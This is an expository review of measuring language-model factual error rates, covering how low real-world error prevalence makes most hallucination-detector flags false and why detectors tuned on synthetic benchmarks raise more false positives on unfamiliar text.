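For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and it states that these do not represent all traffic. Flagging by users selects for errors, much as dataset builders' automatic filters do. If 5% of all responses contain an error, and users are 100 times as likely to flag a response with an error as one without, 84% of the flagged responses contain an error.

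Testing on flagged conversations also favors new models. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that a test built from earlier models' failures should give any newer model a small edge. A new model that was no more accurate overall, but made its mistakes in different places, would still do better on such a test. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each.

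OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often either model makes errors. A 52.5% reduction could be a fall from 40 wrong claims in every hundred to 19, or from 2 to just under 1. The new model also writes shorter answers, so some of the reduction may come from making fewer claims.

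Even a representative sample can mislead if the company has altered the text. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before analysing them. The measured rate of fabricated facts rose in the GPT-5.5 tests, and OpenAI suspects that this removal made some correct responses look fabricated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more careful sampling method, which draws uniformly from eligible ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI uses it there only to forecast rates of disallowed content such as harassment.

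### Why ordinary conversations can contain fewer errors

Many requests don't ask for facts. OpenAI lists writing and coding among ChatGPT's most common uses, and Ren and colleagues removed story and code topics that made up nearly half of their conversations. A poem or a reworded email makes few factual claims, so these requests lower the share of responses that contain an error. They don't lower the share of claims that are wrong, because a response without claims isn't counted in that share. A company that runs a detector on every response will therefore find errors in a smaller share of them than one that first selects the responses that state facts.

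Models may also make fewer errors when users ask about familiar topics, though the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that models made more unsupported claims about names without a Wikipedia page. Results also varied by topic, with support for 93% of GPT-3.5's claims about culture and entertainment but only 80% of its claims about people. However, 52% of the names taken from real conversations had no Wikipedia page. Users evidently ask about obscure things often, so a benchmark based on Wikipedia will miss much of what they ask.

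Web search greatly reduces errors for some models. On FActScore's biographies, it cut the share of wrong claims from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 and from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. It helped much less on LongFact, where models already got most facts right without it. Older systems gained little from search. In 2024 tests by Zhao and colleagues, web access reduced errors only slightly, and one system, Sonar-Large, did better without it.

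OpenAI's production figures are all for models with search available. Many developers who use its models through the API don't use search, so the 4.5% error rate does not apply to their products.

The clearest evidence is for improvement in the models themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI ran old and new models on the same kind of prompts with the same grader. The share of wrong claims fell by 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and by 26% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5. The share of responses with a major error fell by 78% and 44% respectively. Grader error alone could produce differences this large only if it heavily favoured the new models.

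AuthenHallu's replies date from 2023, so they are a limited guide to how often current models make errors. Annotators found errors in 60% of its exchanges about mathematics and numbers, and in 60% of those about dates and times, but many current models would probably get its arithmetic and calendar questions right.

### Differences between kinds of use

Error rates differ widely between tasks, which an average over all conversations does not show. In the HalluPeer study, experts found errors in only 1.7% of the real peer reviews. OpenAI also reports low rates for GPT-5.2 in five fields where false statements can be harmful: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. It used a classifier to pick out ChatGPT prompts in these fields, and with search on, the error rate was below 1% in each. On these figures, a current model with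 search is not especially error-prone on ordinary users' questions about law and news.

Harder questions in the same fields give much worse results. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects including law, health and business, GPT-5.5 had a "hallucination rate" of 85.5%, compared with 36.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 49.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partly wrong answers and abstentions. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 34 wrong and declined 6 would have a rate of 85%, although only 34% of its answers were wrong. The benchmark mainly measures whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, and gives little information about how often a lawyer's or a patient's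 question gets a false answer.

Work with documents produces more errors, at least of one kind. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on the sort of task a reporter might give them. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They then asked each tool five questions, from very broad to very specific, giving it 10, 100 or 300 of the documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100.

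Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. The paper gives the counts as 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini, but ChatGPT produced only 10 responses, so the two counts are probably swapped. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 18% to 45%. One person did all the annotation, and Hagar and colleagues describe the findings as directional.

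The documents and the task are realistic, but the questions came from researchers, so this is not deployment data either. The 30% figure is higher than OpenAI's figure of under 1% for legal and news prompts partly because it counts responses, while OpenAI's hallucination rates normally count claims. The two figures also differ in what counts as an error. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they described a document's purpose or intended audience without any basis in the text, or turned a senator's opinion into a plain statement of fact. These are faithfulness errors, and some of the statements may well have been true, so a grader that checks claims against the web could pass many of them. A reporter who printed them would still be attributing to a source something it does not contain.

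## Why rare errors make most flags false

Current models get a few percent of their claims wrong in ordinary use, while about half the items in a typical synthetic dataset contain an error. This difference alone can make most of a detector's flags false in ordinary use, even if the detector had good precision on the dataset and still recognises errors just as well. Its false positive rate often rises on unfamiliar text too, which adds more false flags.

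### From counts to a formula

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate checks 1,000 claims. If 500 of them are wrong, it flags 450 of those and 50 of the 500 correct ones, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 45 of those and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 32% of its flags are right. The detector's recall and false positive rate are the same in both cases, but in the second there are a tenth as many errors to catch and nearly twice as many correct claims to flag by mistake.

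| Prevalence | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

For prevalence *p*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the detector correctly flags a share *pR* of all items and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*F*. Therefore

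precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The same expression gives the precision of a dataset builder's filter, and a flag likewise multiplies the odds of an error by *R*/*F*. That ratio is nine for the detector in the table, so when one claim in a hundred is wrong, a flag raises the odds of an error from 1:99 to 1:11. Most flags are false whenever *p* / (1 − *p*) is smaller than *F*/*R*, which for this detector means whenever fewer than 10% of claims are wrong.

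Real detectors have similar rates. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports on one that checked 2,700 responses from RAGTruth. It caught 740 of the 943 responses with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 176 of the other 1,757, for a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 10%. Its precision was 81% in this sample, where more than a third of the responses had unsupported content. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 29% if 5% of responses had unsupported content, and 7% if 1% did.

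The clearest direct measurement of this effect comes from finance. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that looks for official economic announcements by searching stock-futures prices for sudden jumps. Official records showed which detections were real. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, every time window contained an announcement, and the program's precision was 100%. On first Fridays of the month, 82% of the windows contained one, and precision was 91%. On business days around the middle of the month, only 10.5% did, and precision fell to 18%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted.

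The program's perfect score on the Federal Reserve dates was uninformative, because that set had no empty windows and so couldn't produce a false positive. The same program flagged about a third of the empty windows in the other two sets.

The formula can also be turned around to find the false positive rate needed for a wanted precision *q*:

*F* = *R* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

At 5% prevalence, a detector with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of 4.7% to reach 50% precision, and about 0.5% to reach 90% precision. At 1% prevalence, it needs rates of 0.9% and 0.1%. Improving recall helps much less than reducing false positives. At 1% prevalence, raising the recall of the detector in the table to 100% increases its precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas halving its false positive rate increases it to 15%.

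Balanced test sets are often too small to measure rates this low. The Korean financial test set described earlier has 404 faithful dialogues. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.9%. At 1% prevalence, its precision could therefore be excellent, or about half of its flags could be wrong.

### Many checks on one response

A response usually makes many claims, and the detector can raise a false alarm on any of them. The detector in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) flags an entire answer if it finds a single unfaithful claim. The rule is sensible, since an average could hide one bad claim among nineteen good ones, but it means that a faithful answer is more likely to be flagged the more claims it makes, even if the false positive rate per claim is small.

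If the detector wrongly flags each correct claim with probability *F*, independently of the others, a response with *n* correct claims and no errors gets at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For *F* = 3% and *n* = 20, this is 46%. Reducing that probability to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.26% per claim.

Statisticians face the same problem when they test many hypotheses at once. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a school district that evaluates a useless reading app on 20 outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a spurious result. The district should expect one spurious result on average, whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%.

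When a detector wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, a response with 20 correct claims gets 0.6 false flags on average, however the flags are distributed. The share of these responses with at least one flag can range from 3%, if every claim in a flagged response is flagged, to 60%, if no response gets more than one. False flags probably cluster in practice, for example when a search returns pages about the wrong person and the detector rejects half the biography, so the 46% expected from independent errors is probably too high.

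The one-claim rule also makes a detector look better at finding errors. Suppose one claim in a 20-claim response is wrong, and the detector catches 70% of wrong claims. It will flag about 83% of such responses, because a false alarm on any of the 19 correct claims also flags the response. In about a sixth of the responses it flags, the detector has missed the error and flagged only correct claims.

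Looking up one claim in several places has a similar effect. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. One of its experiments searched for each reference's title in three bibliographic databases. Flagging a reference if any database lacked it caught 83.5% of the false references but also flagged 72.9% of the genuine ones, because each database has gaps. Flagging only references that all three lacked reduced these figures to 25.1% and 4.9%. This rule missed more false references because a title search can't catch a real paper cited with the wrong authors or venue. Even so, a flag under the stricter rule multiplied the odds that a reference was false by about five, compared with only 1.1 under the looser rule.

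### Errors in real peer reviews

*HalluPeer*, from September 2026, allows a comparison between synthetic and real text. Its researchers collected about 38,000 reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine learning conference. They defined 205 narrow kinds of error, such as changing the year of a citation, and used the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to rewrite individual sentences to include them. An automatic check discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning. They then trained detectors on the altered and unaltered reviews from ICLR 2024.

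The test on real data used the 1,161 NeurIPS reviews mentioned earlier. Two experts had found the 20 errors in them without seeing any detector's output. The precision figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False positives, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
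| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on synthetic errors | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |

Training on synthetic errors helped both Qwen models find more errors and raise fewer false alarms, but more than nine in ten of their flags were still false. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, missed three errors and wrongly flagged only three reviews. When errors are this rare, most of a detector's flags are right only if its false positive rate is very low. At Opus 4.7's recall, the rate has to be below about 1.5%, and it was 0.3%.

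The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the trained Qwen3-32B's recall runs from 84% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.7's recall and precision are both 17 out of 20, each with an interval of 64% to 95%. The other detectors' low precision is much more certain because it is based on hundreds of false positives.

The experts may have missed some errors that the detectors correctly flagged, but probably too few to matter. In a separate exercise, the researchers ran their trained detector on 13,803 human-written NeurIPS reviews, and experts inspected 200 consecutive flags. They confirmed only 11, or 5.5%, even though this time the detector had pointed them to the suspected mistake. In one of the 11, a reviewer wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3, when the paper named Phi-2.

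The researchers regard recall as the most important measure when errors are this rare, and propose using the trained Qwen3-32B as a first screen. It flagged 272 of 1,161 reviews and caught all 20 known errors. A person or a stronger model could then check the flagged reviews, and would find one error in about every 14 rather than one in 58. That check is necessary because if a conference sent each flag straight to the reviewer as a correction, 252 of the 272 messages would be wrong. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they and the missed errors cause.

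### How much of the fall comes from prevalence

The trained Qwen3-32B had done far better on synthetic NeurIPS reviews, with an accuracy of 86%, a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. The share of these reviews that contained errors, *p*, follows from those figures. The detector missed errors in 0.15*p* of all reviews and wrongly flagged 0.85*p* × 0.13 / 0.87, or about 0.13*p*. Together these mistakes made up 14% of all reviews, so *p* was about 50% and the false positive rate was about 13%.

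On the real reviews, the false positive rate was 22%. So two things had got worse, and we can change them one at a time in the formula.

| | Prevalence | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reviews | 50% | 13% | 85% | 87% |
| Change prevalence | 1.7% | 13% | 85% | 10% |
| Change false positive rate too | 1.7% | 22% | 85% | 6% |
| Change recall too (real reviews) | 1.7% | 22% | 100% | 7% |

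Lower prevalence accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision. Raising only the false positive rate, with half the reviews still containing errors, would have left precision at 79%. The drop in prevalence divided the odds that a flag was right by 57, while the higher false positive rate divided them by 1.7. Better training data could reverse the rise in the false positive rate, but it couldn't change how rare errors are.

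At least one checker has done better on realistic text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited a program that checked claims in answers about European heart guidelines. The program flagged 141 to 157 claims for each of four versions of the answering system. Only 45% to 51% of the flags were true errors, so counting every flag as an error would have roughly doubled the error count. The other flags were the checker's own mistakes, or differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines.

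### Measures that hide the problem

Many detector evaluations would not show such a fall. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, uses AUROC, accuracy and F1. The table below applies several common measures to the real reviews from *HalluPeer*. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of error-free items that the detector passes. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between flags and errors, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

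| Measure | Qwen3-32B, trained | Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.0% | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.24 | 0.85 | undefined |
| Precision | 7.4% | 85.0% | undefined |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures, since a program that never flags anything scores 98.3%. Balanced accuracy fixes that problem, but it gives the 20 reviews with errors as much total weight as the 1,141 without. The two detectors therefore look almost equally good, although 85% of one detector's flags are correct, compared with 7% of the other's.

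F1 exposes the difference here only because it was calculated on data with realistic prevalence. On the synthetic reviews, the trained Qwen3-32B had an F1 of 0.86. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* recommends F1 for skewed data, while *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists it among the measures that strong imbalance can make misleading. The recommendation is reasonable if the test data are as skewed as the data in real use, which is not true of a balanced benchmark. The same condition applies to MCC, which was 0.72 on the synthetic reviews.

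The detector with the higher F1 on a benchmark can have the lower F1 when errors are rarer. On the references that Kim and colleagues tested, 54% of which were false, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 of 0.89 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.63. Opus caught 91% of the false references and Gemini caught 48%, but Opus also wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones, compared with 5% for Gemini. If 2% of references were false, precision would be 10.7% for Opus and 16.3% for Gemini, and Gemini would have the higher F1, at 0.24 against 0.19.

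Even those figures may be too high. An audit found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or 1.1%. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of references that are false could be well below 2%. At 0.5%, Opus's precision would be 2.9%. Which of two detectors has the higher precision depends only on *R*/*F*, so it doesn't change with prevalence as long as their rates stay the same.

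AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks wrong items above right ones, has the opposite weakness because it doesn't change with prevalence. That makes it good for comparing detectors across datasets, but a detector can score 0.9 whether half its flags are false or nearly all of them are. AUROC also covers every threshold, including those at which the detector would flag most of the correct text. When errors are rare, only thresholds with very few false positives are useful, and they make up a small part of the range it covers.

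A precision-recall curve plots a detector's precision at each level of recall as the threshold moves. The area under the curve (AUPRC, or PR-AUC) is roughly the average precision. For a detector that guesses at random, the area equals the prevalence of errors.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) test a detector that reads a small model's internal activations and marks the token where each false passage begins. Only 265 of the 10,985 tokens in the test set (2.4%) were starting points. The detector's AUROC was high, at 0.895, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.362, where chance is 0.024 and a perfect score is 1. At the setting they used, it found 23% of the starting points. It wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of the other tokens, but these made up 46% of its flags. Some of these false flags may have fallen just after the start of a real error,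 and all the results come from a single training run.

The area under a precision-recall curve (AUPRC) means little without knowing how common errors are. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), one detector had an AUPRC of 73% even though its AUROC was 37%, worse than guessing. The model it was checking had made errors in 76.5% of its answers, so random guessing would have had a higher AUPRC, about 76.5%.

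Some evaluations report both AUROC and AUPRC. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) does so because correct answers may outnumber errors. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common belief that AUPRC is always the better choice when errors are rare. It accepts that precision-recall curves may suit the aims of deployment better, but argues that this doesn't make the area under them a better score in general, and that AUROC at least has the same meaning on every dataset. Precision-recall curves are also hard to estimate when there are few errors, as *Resolving power* (2023) points out. The real peer reviews contain 20 errors, so each additional miss lowers recall by five percentage points.

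Neither area shows how many flags will be false at the chosen threshold. Calculating that requires the recall and false positive rate at that threshold, along with an estimate of prevalence. Readers also need to check how a paper defines these terms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI systems that criticise scientific papers, defines the "false-positive rate" as the share of flags that a panel judged clearly false. By this definition, Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 1.0% on astrophysics papers, but that does not measure how many sound passages it would flag. The definition can also make an improvement look like a setback. When GPT-5.5 reviewed machine learning papers with a more structured prompt, its false positives fell from 12 to 9, but its flags fell from 131 to 69, so the "false-positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%.

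## Why detectors flag more correct text outside their training data

The third premise is that a detector tuned on designed datasets keeps its thresholds and tendencies on other text. The precision formula treats the false positive rate as a constant, but in *HalluPeer* it rose from about 13% on synthetic reviews to 22% on real ones. Rarer errors alone can't cause this rise. The rate changes when error-free text differs from the text developers used to tune the detector. Several mechanisms can raise the rate, and some can also make a detector flag too little.

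### Expecting errors because the training data had many

A trained detector combines the evidence in a text with a starting estimate, learned from its training data, of how common errors are. Suppose 96% of its training examples contain an error, so it starts from odds of 24:1 that a text contains one. If a correct text resembles the training data, its cues might divide those odds by 100, to about 1:4, and the detector passes it. Unfamiliar text has fewer of the cues the detector learned to use. If the cues in a correct but unfamiliar text divide the odds only by 5, to about 5:1, the detector flags it.

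A detector trained on text in which 5% of examples contain an error makes the opposite mistake and misses errors. It starts with odds of 1:19 that an example contains an error. Weak evidence that multiplies those odds by 5 raises them only to about 1:4, which is too low for the detector to flag the error.

Huang and Lane report that the 96% is the real figure for PsiloQA's training data. They ran seven detectors on their benchmark's 6,461 texts, which cover six tasks, including translation and biographies. Six are trained models: MiniCheck, AlignScore, PsiloQA, LettuceDetect, FAVA and a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on RAGTruth. The seventh is GPT-5-mini, instructed to list unsupported spans. The main measure is F1 over the marked words.

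PsiloQA scored 0.556 on Mu-SHROOM and 0.547 on the Zhou summaries, where annotators marked a third to a half of the words. It scored 0.072 on RAGTruth's questions about a supplied text, where annotators marked about 4% of the words. Its recall on biographies was 0.99, but its precision was 0.24, which is close to the share of words annotators marked, so it must have flagged nearly every word.

PsiloQA's precision of 0.05 and recall of 0.17 on the RAGTruth questions look odd for a detector that flags too much, but this is probably because Huang and Lane score each text separately and then average the scores. An error-free text apparently scores 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. If so, at most 5% of the answers were error-free and left unflagged by PsiloQA. About two-thirds of RAGTruth's test responses contain no errors, and the share is probably higher for questions,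 so PsiloQA flagged something in more than nine in ten of the error-free answers.

The RAGTruth-trained model has the opposite bias and flags too few words. Few words in its training summaries were unsupported, and it flagged a similarly small share in other summaries, regardless of how many were actually unsupported. On the Zhou summaries, 91% of which contain an error, its recall was only 0.42. The mismatch between training and test data caused these missed errors, just as it caused PsiloQA's false positives.

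The next table averages the published span-level F1 scores over the three RAGTruth sets and over the other six sets. It leaves out MiniCheck and AlignScore, which label only whole sentences.

| Detector | Three RAGTruth sets | Other six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on RAGTruth | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| FAVA | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.56 | 0.46 |
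| PsiloQA | 0.07 | 0.35 |

The model trained on RAGTruth has the best overall score in the benchmark, 0.518, but RAGTruth supplies all the texts for two of the six tasks and some for a third. On the other datasets, the model did only slightly better than the one trained on PsiloQA. Prompted GPT-5-mini came second overall, at 0.498, and its scores varied least across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.12 to 0.21 for the four trained models in the table.

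However, prompting doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. On texts without errors, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged an F1 of 0.13 when it answered immediately and 0.67 when it reasoned first. Each of these texts appears to score 1 if the model flags nothing and 0 otherwise, which would mean it flagged something in 87% of them without reasoning and in 33% with it.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of how common errors were in the training data. PsiloQA also differs from the other detectors in size and in how its training examples were produced. LettuceDetect and the Llama 2 model were trained on the same RAGTruth data, yet recall on the Zhou summaries was 0.75 for LettuceDetect and 0.42 for the Llama 2 model. A cleaner experiment would train one model several times and change only the share of errors in the training data.

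Some of the missed errors may not be errors. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of 10,066 annotated spans, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these misses to faulty labels. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's verdicts by hand, but if they are right, about 16% of all annotated spans are doubtful.

### Learning how the errors were made

A detector can also learn to recognise the procedure that created the errors. If a language model wrote every false answer in a dataset and people wrote every true one, a detector could score well by separating machine-written text from human text. It would then flag correct chatbot replies, because a machine wrote them.

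In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods, most of which read a model's internal activations. In their setup, the prompts for four of the six datasets contained both a correct and a false answer. A simple measure of word overlap between the two answers, which needs no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.89 on legal questions. One of their own methods reached a perfect 1.0 on MedHallu, a medical dataset, which they attribute to how the dataset was built.

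These results discredit high scores from that set-up, but they don't prove that an injected error can be recognized as injected when a detector is given only one answer. The word-overlap measure uses both answers, which no detector has in real use. HaluEval's original test also gives the detector only one answer at a time.

In a more direct check, HalluPeer tested its detectors on errors written by two models other than Qwen3-32B, which wrote the training errors. On the main task, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. So the detectors had not just learned patterns specific to Qwen3-32B, though they could have learned patterns that all three models share.

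In medical data too, one could easily blame injection for a wider problem with new datasets. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports on detectors trained on the activations of BioMistral-7B, a small medical model. The detector trained on the artificial part of PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, had an AUROC of 0.954 on that part, but 0.499 and 0.474 on two other sets of medical questions, which is no better than guessing. A detector trained on the labelled part did about as badly on the same two sets, at 0.539 and 0.494. The change of dataset seems to matter more here than whether the training data were artificial.

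### Thresholds set on other data

A threshold can cause many false positives even if the scores don't change. Cherif chose thresholds that maximised F1 on one set of questions and applied them to another. The small models in that study were usually wrong on TruthfulQA and Natural Questions but seldom on ARC-Challenge. Thresholds chosen on either of the first two datasets gave an average F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.85 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.06 on ARC-Challenge.

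The high scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.96 on TruthfulQA, though only 0.05 on ARC-Challenge. When nearly every answer is wrong, maximising F1 favours a threshold so low that the detector flags almost everything. Only 14 of the 200 TruthfulQA answers were correct, so false positives among them barely lower F1. The false positive rate may have been high all along because tuning on this data gave no incentive to lower it.

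Thresholds from ARC-Challenge instead flagged too little on other datasets, giving an F1 of 0.41 on Natural Questions and 0.39 on TruthfulQA. The ARC-Challenge sample contained only five errors, so those thresholds were partly due to chance.

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact. The detectors scored each summary for consistency with its article and flagged those that fell below a threshold. The best thresholds were higher for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than for XSum, a set of very short news summaries. XSum summaries reword their sources more, so even accurate ones tend to score low, and a threshold chosen for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries would flag too many of them. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the detectors' balanced accuracy was also about ten points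 lower for summaries from the newest models than for those from the oldest, though the results for XSum were mixed.

### Scores that follow topic, format or length

Some detectors do well on a benchmark because their scores track something that happens to accompany errors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a link between errors and the type of task in RAGTruth. Llama-2-7B made errors in 86% of its descriptions of structured data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

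Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a naive baseline that flags every description of structured data and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, even though it doesn't use the response at all. ReDeEP, a leading detector that tracks how a model uses supplied text and its own memory, scored 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version. Two other detectors that use activations, SEP and SAPLMA, scored 0.714 and 0.704. On descriptions of structured data alone, ReDeEP's AUROC fell to 0.395, worse than guessing. A simple probe on the activations also identified without error whether the prompt contained structured data.

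A detector that relies on a cue associated with errors in its training data will raise false alarms wherever that cue appears without the errors. Unfamiliar formats can also cause false alarms. AlignScore's precision on sentences describing structured data was only 0.25 in SHAM-Bench, and Huang and Lane suggest that its training had included no such data.

Topic can shift scores in the same way. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested three statistics of a model's activations on questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and word counts. One statistic separated badly wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, but only 0.57 on the three topics combined. Scores differed more between topics than between right and wrong answers, so a single threshold mostly sorted answers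 by topic.

Yeats and colleagues largely fixed this by comparing each answer with close variants of itself. They added or subtracted 1, 2 or 5 from the number in the answer, recalculated the statistic for each variant, and measured how far the original answer's value stood out from the others. For small errors on the mixed topics, AUROC rose from about 0.55 to between 0.89 and 0.96. The method suits short numerical answers in a fixed template, but it is much less clear which variants to use for a paragraph of medical advice.

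Length is another such cue. *The Illusion of Progress* found that incorrect answers to short factual questions tended to be longer than correct ones. Scores from one detector, Eigenscore, had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with answer length for the two models tested. For answers from Mistral-7B, the average length of several sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713, slightly better than Eigenscore's 0.694. A user who asks for a detailed explanation will get a long answer whether or not it is accurate, so a detector that relies on length would flag many correct answers.

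The direction of the link with length also varies between models. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own words, had a correlation with length of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.42 for Mistral-7B. A developer who learned to correct for length on one model could therefore find the opposite effect on another.

### Tests on unfamiliar datasets and models

Dubanowska and colleagues also directly tested how detectors perform on new tasks. One of their detectors uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They trained it on RAGTruth's question answering. On that task, its published precision and recall imply that it caught 41 of 52 answers with errors and wrongly flagged 37 of 98 error-free ones, a false positive rate of 38%. On summaries and descriptions of structured data, it flagged all 300 responses, including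 126 error-free ones, a false positive rate of 100%.

When SAPLMA was trained on descriptions of structured data, it flagged practically every answer to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. But when it was trained on question answering, it caught only about 0.5% of the errors in SQuAD answers. Across all the methods trained on all of RAGTruth, AUROC on SQuAD was between 0.48 and 0.55. Dubanowska and colleagues accept that a newer method, or a narrower definition of hallucination, might do better.

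*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that classifiers built on the activations of selected neurons failed in a new domain, with some results below chance. The paper concludes that each new domain needs its own labelled errors.

There is weaker evidence that the ranking of detectors reverses from one model to another. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) compared four detectors on trivia answers from two small models compressed to run on ordinary devices. A detector that simply compares wording across repeated answers ranked first for Llama-3.2-3B and third for Qwen2.5-3B, while semantic entropy ranked last for Llama and first for Qwen. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80.

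The data are compatible with a reversal in the detectors' ranking, but also with no real difference between the detectors. Two random rankings of four detectors would disagree at least this much one time in six. The models also answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly, and the detectors' confidence intervals overlap.

Some apparent detector failures on new data may be labelling errors. Mittal and Mittal report that, on TruthfulQA, a program that matched words with the reference answers marked about 60% of the models' answers as correct, although models of this size usually get fewer than 30% right. Against these labels, all four detectors scored close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 on the trivia questions. When the program marks a wrong answer as correct, a detector that correctly flags the answer is counted as raising a false positive.

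A detector's recall can also change with the model under test. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) asked four models each question three times and separated errors that a model mostly repeated from errors that varied between attempts. The repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of a model's errors, depending on the model and dataset, and detectors that look for disagreement between answers tend to miss them. Such a detector could miss far more errors on a new model, even if its threshold and false positive rate stayed the same.

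### Detectors that transfer well

Some detectors keep working on new text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tested probes on text from models other than the one that produced the training text. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for the original model.

*CHORD* (2026) seems to contradict this. It trained three kinds of detector on each of three models with about 8 billion parameters, and AUROC fell almost to chance when a detector was used on a different model. The results probably differ because the first study used the same model and probe on text from different writers, while *CHORD* applied detectors trained on one model's activations to another's. Two models can represent the same information in quite different ways.

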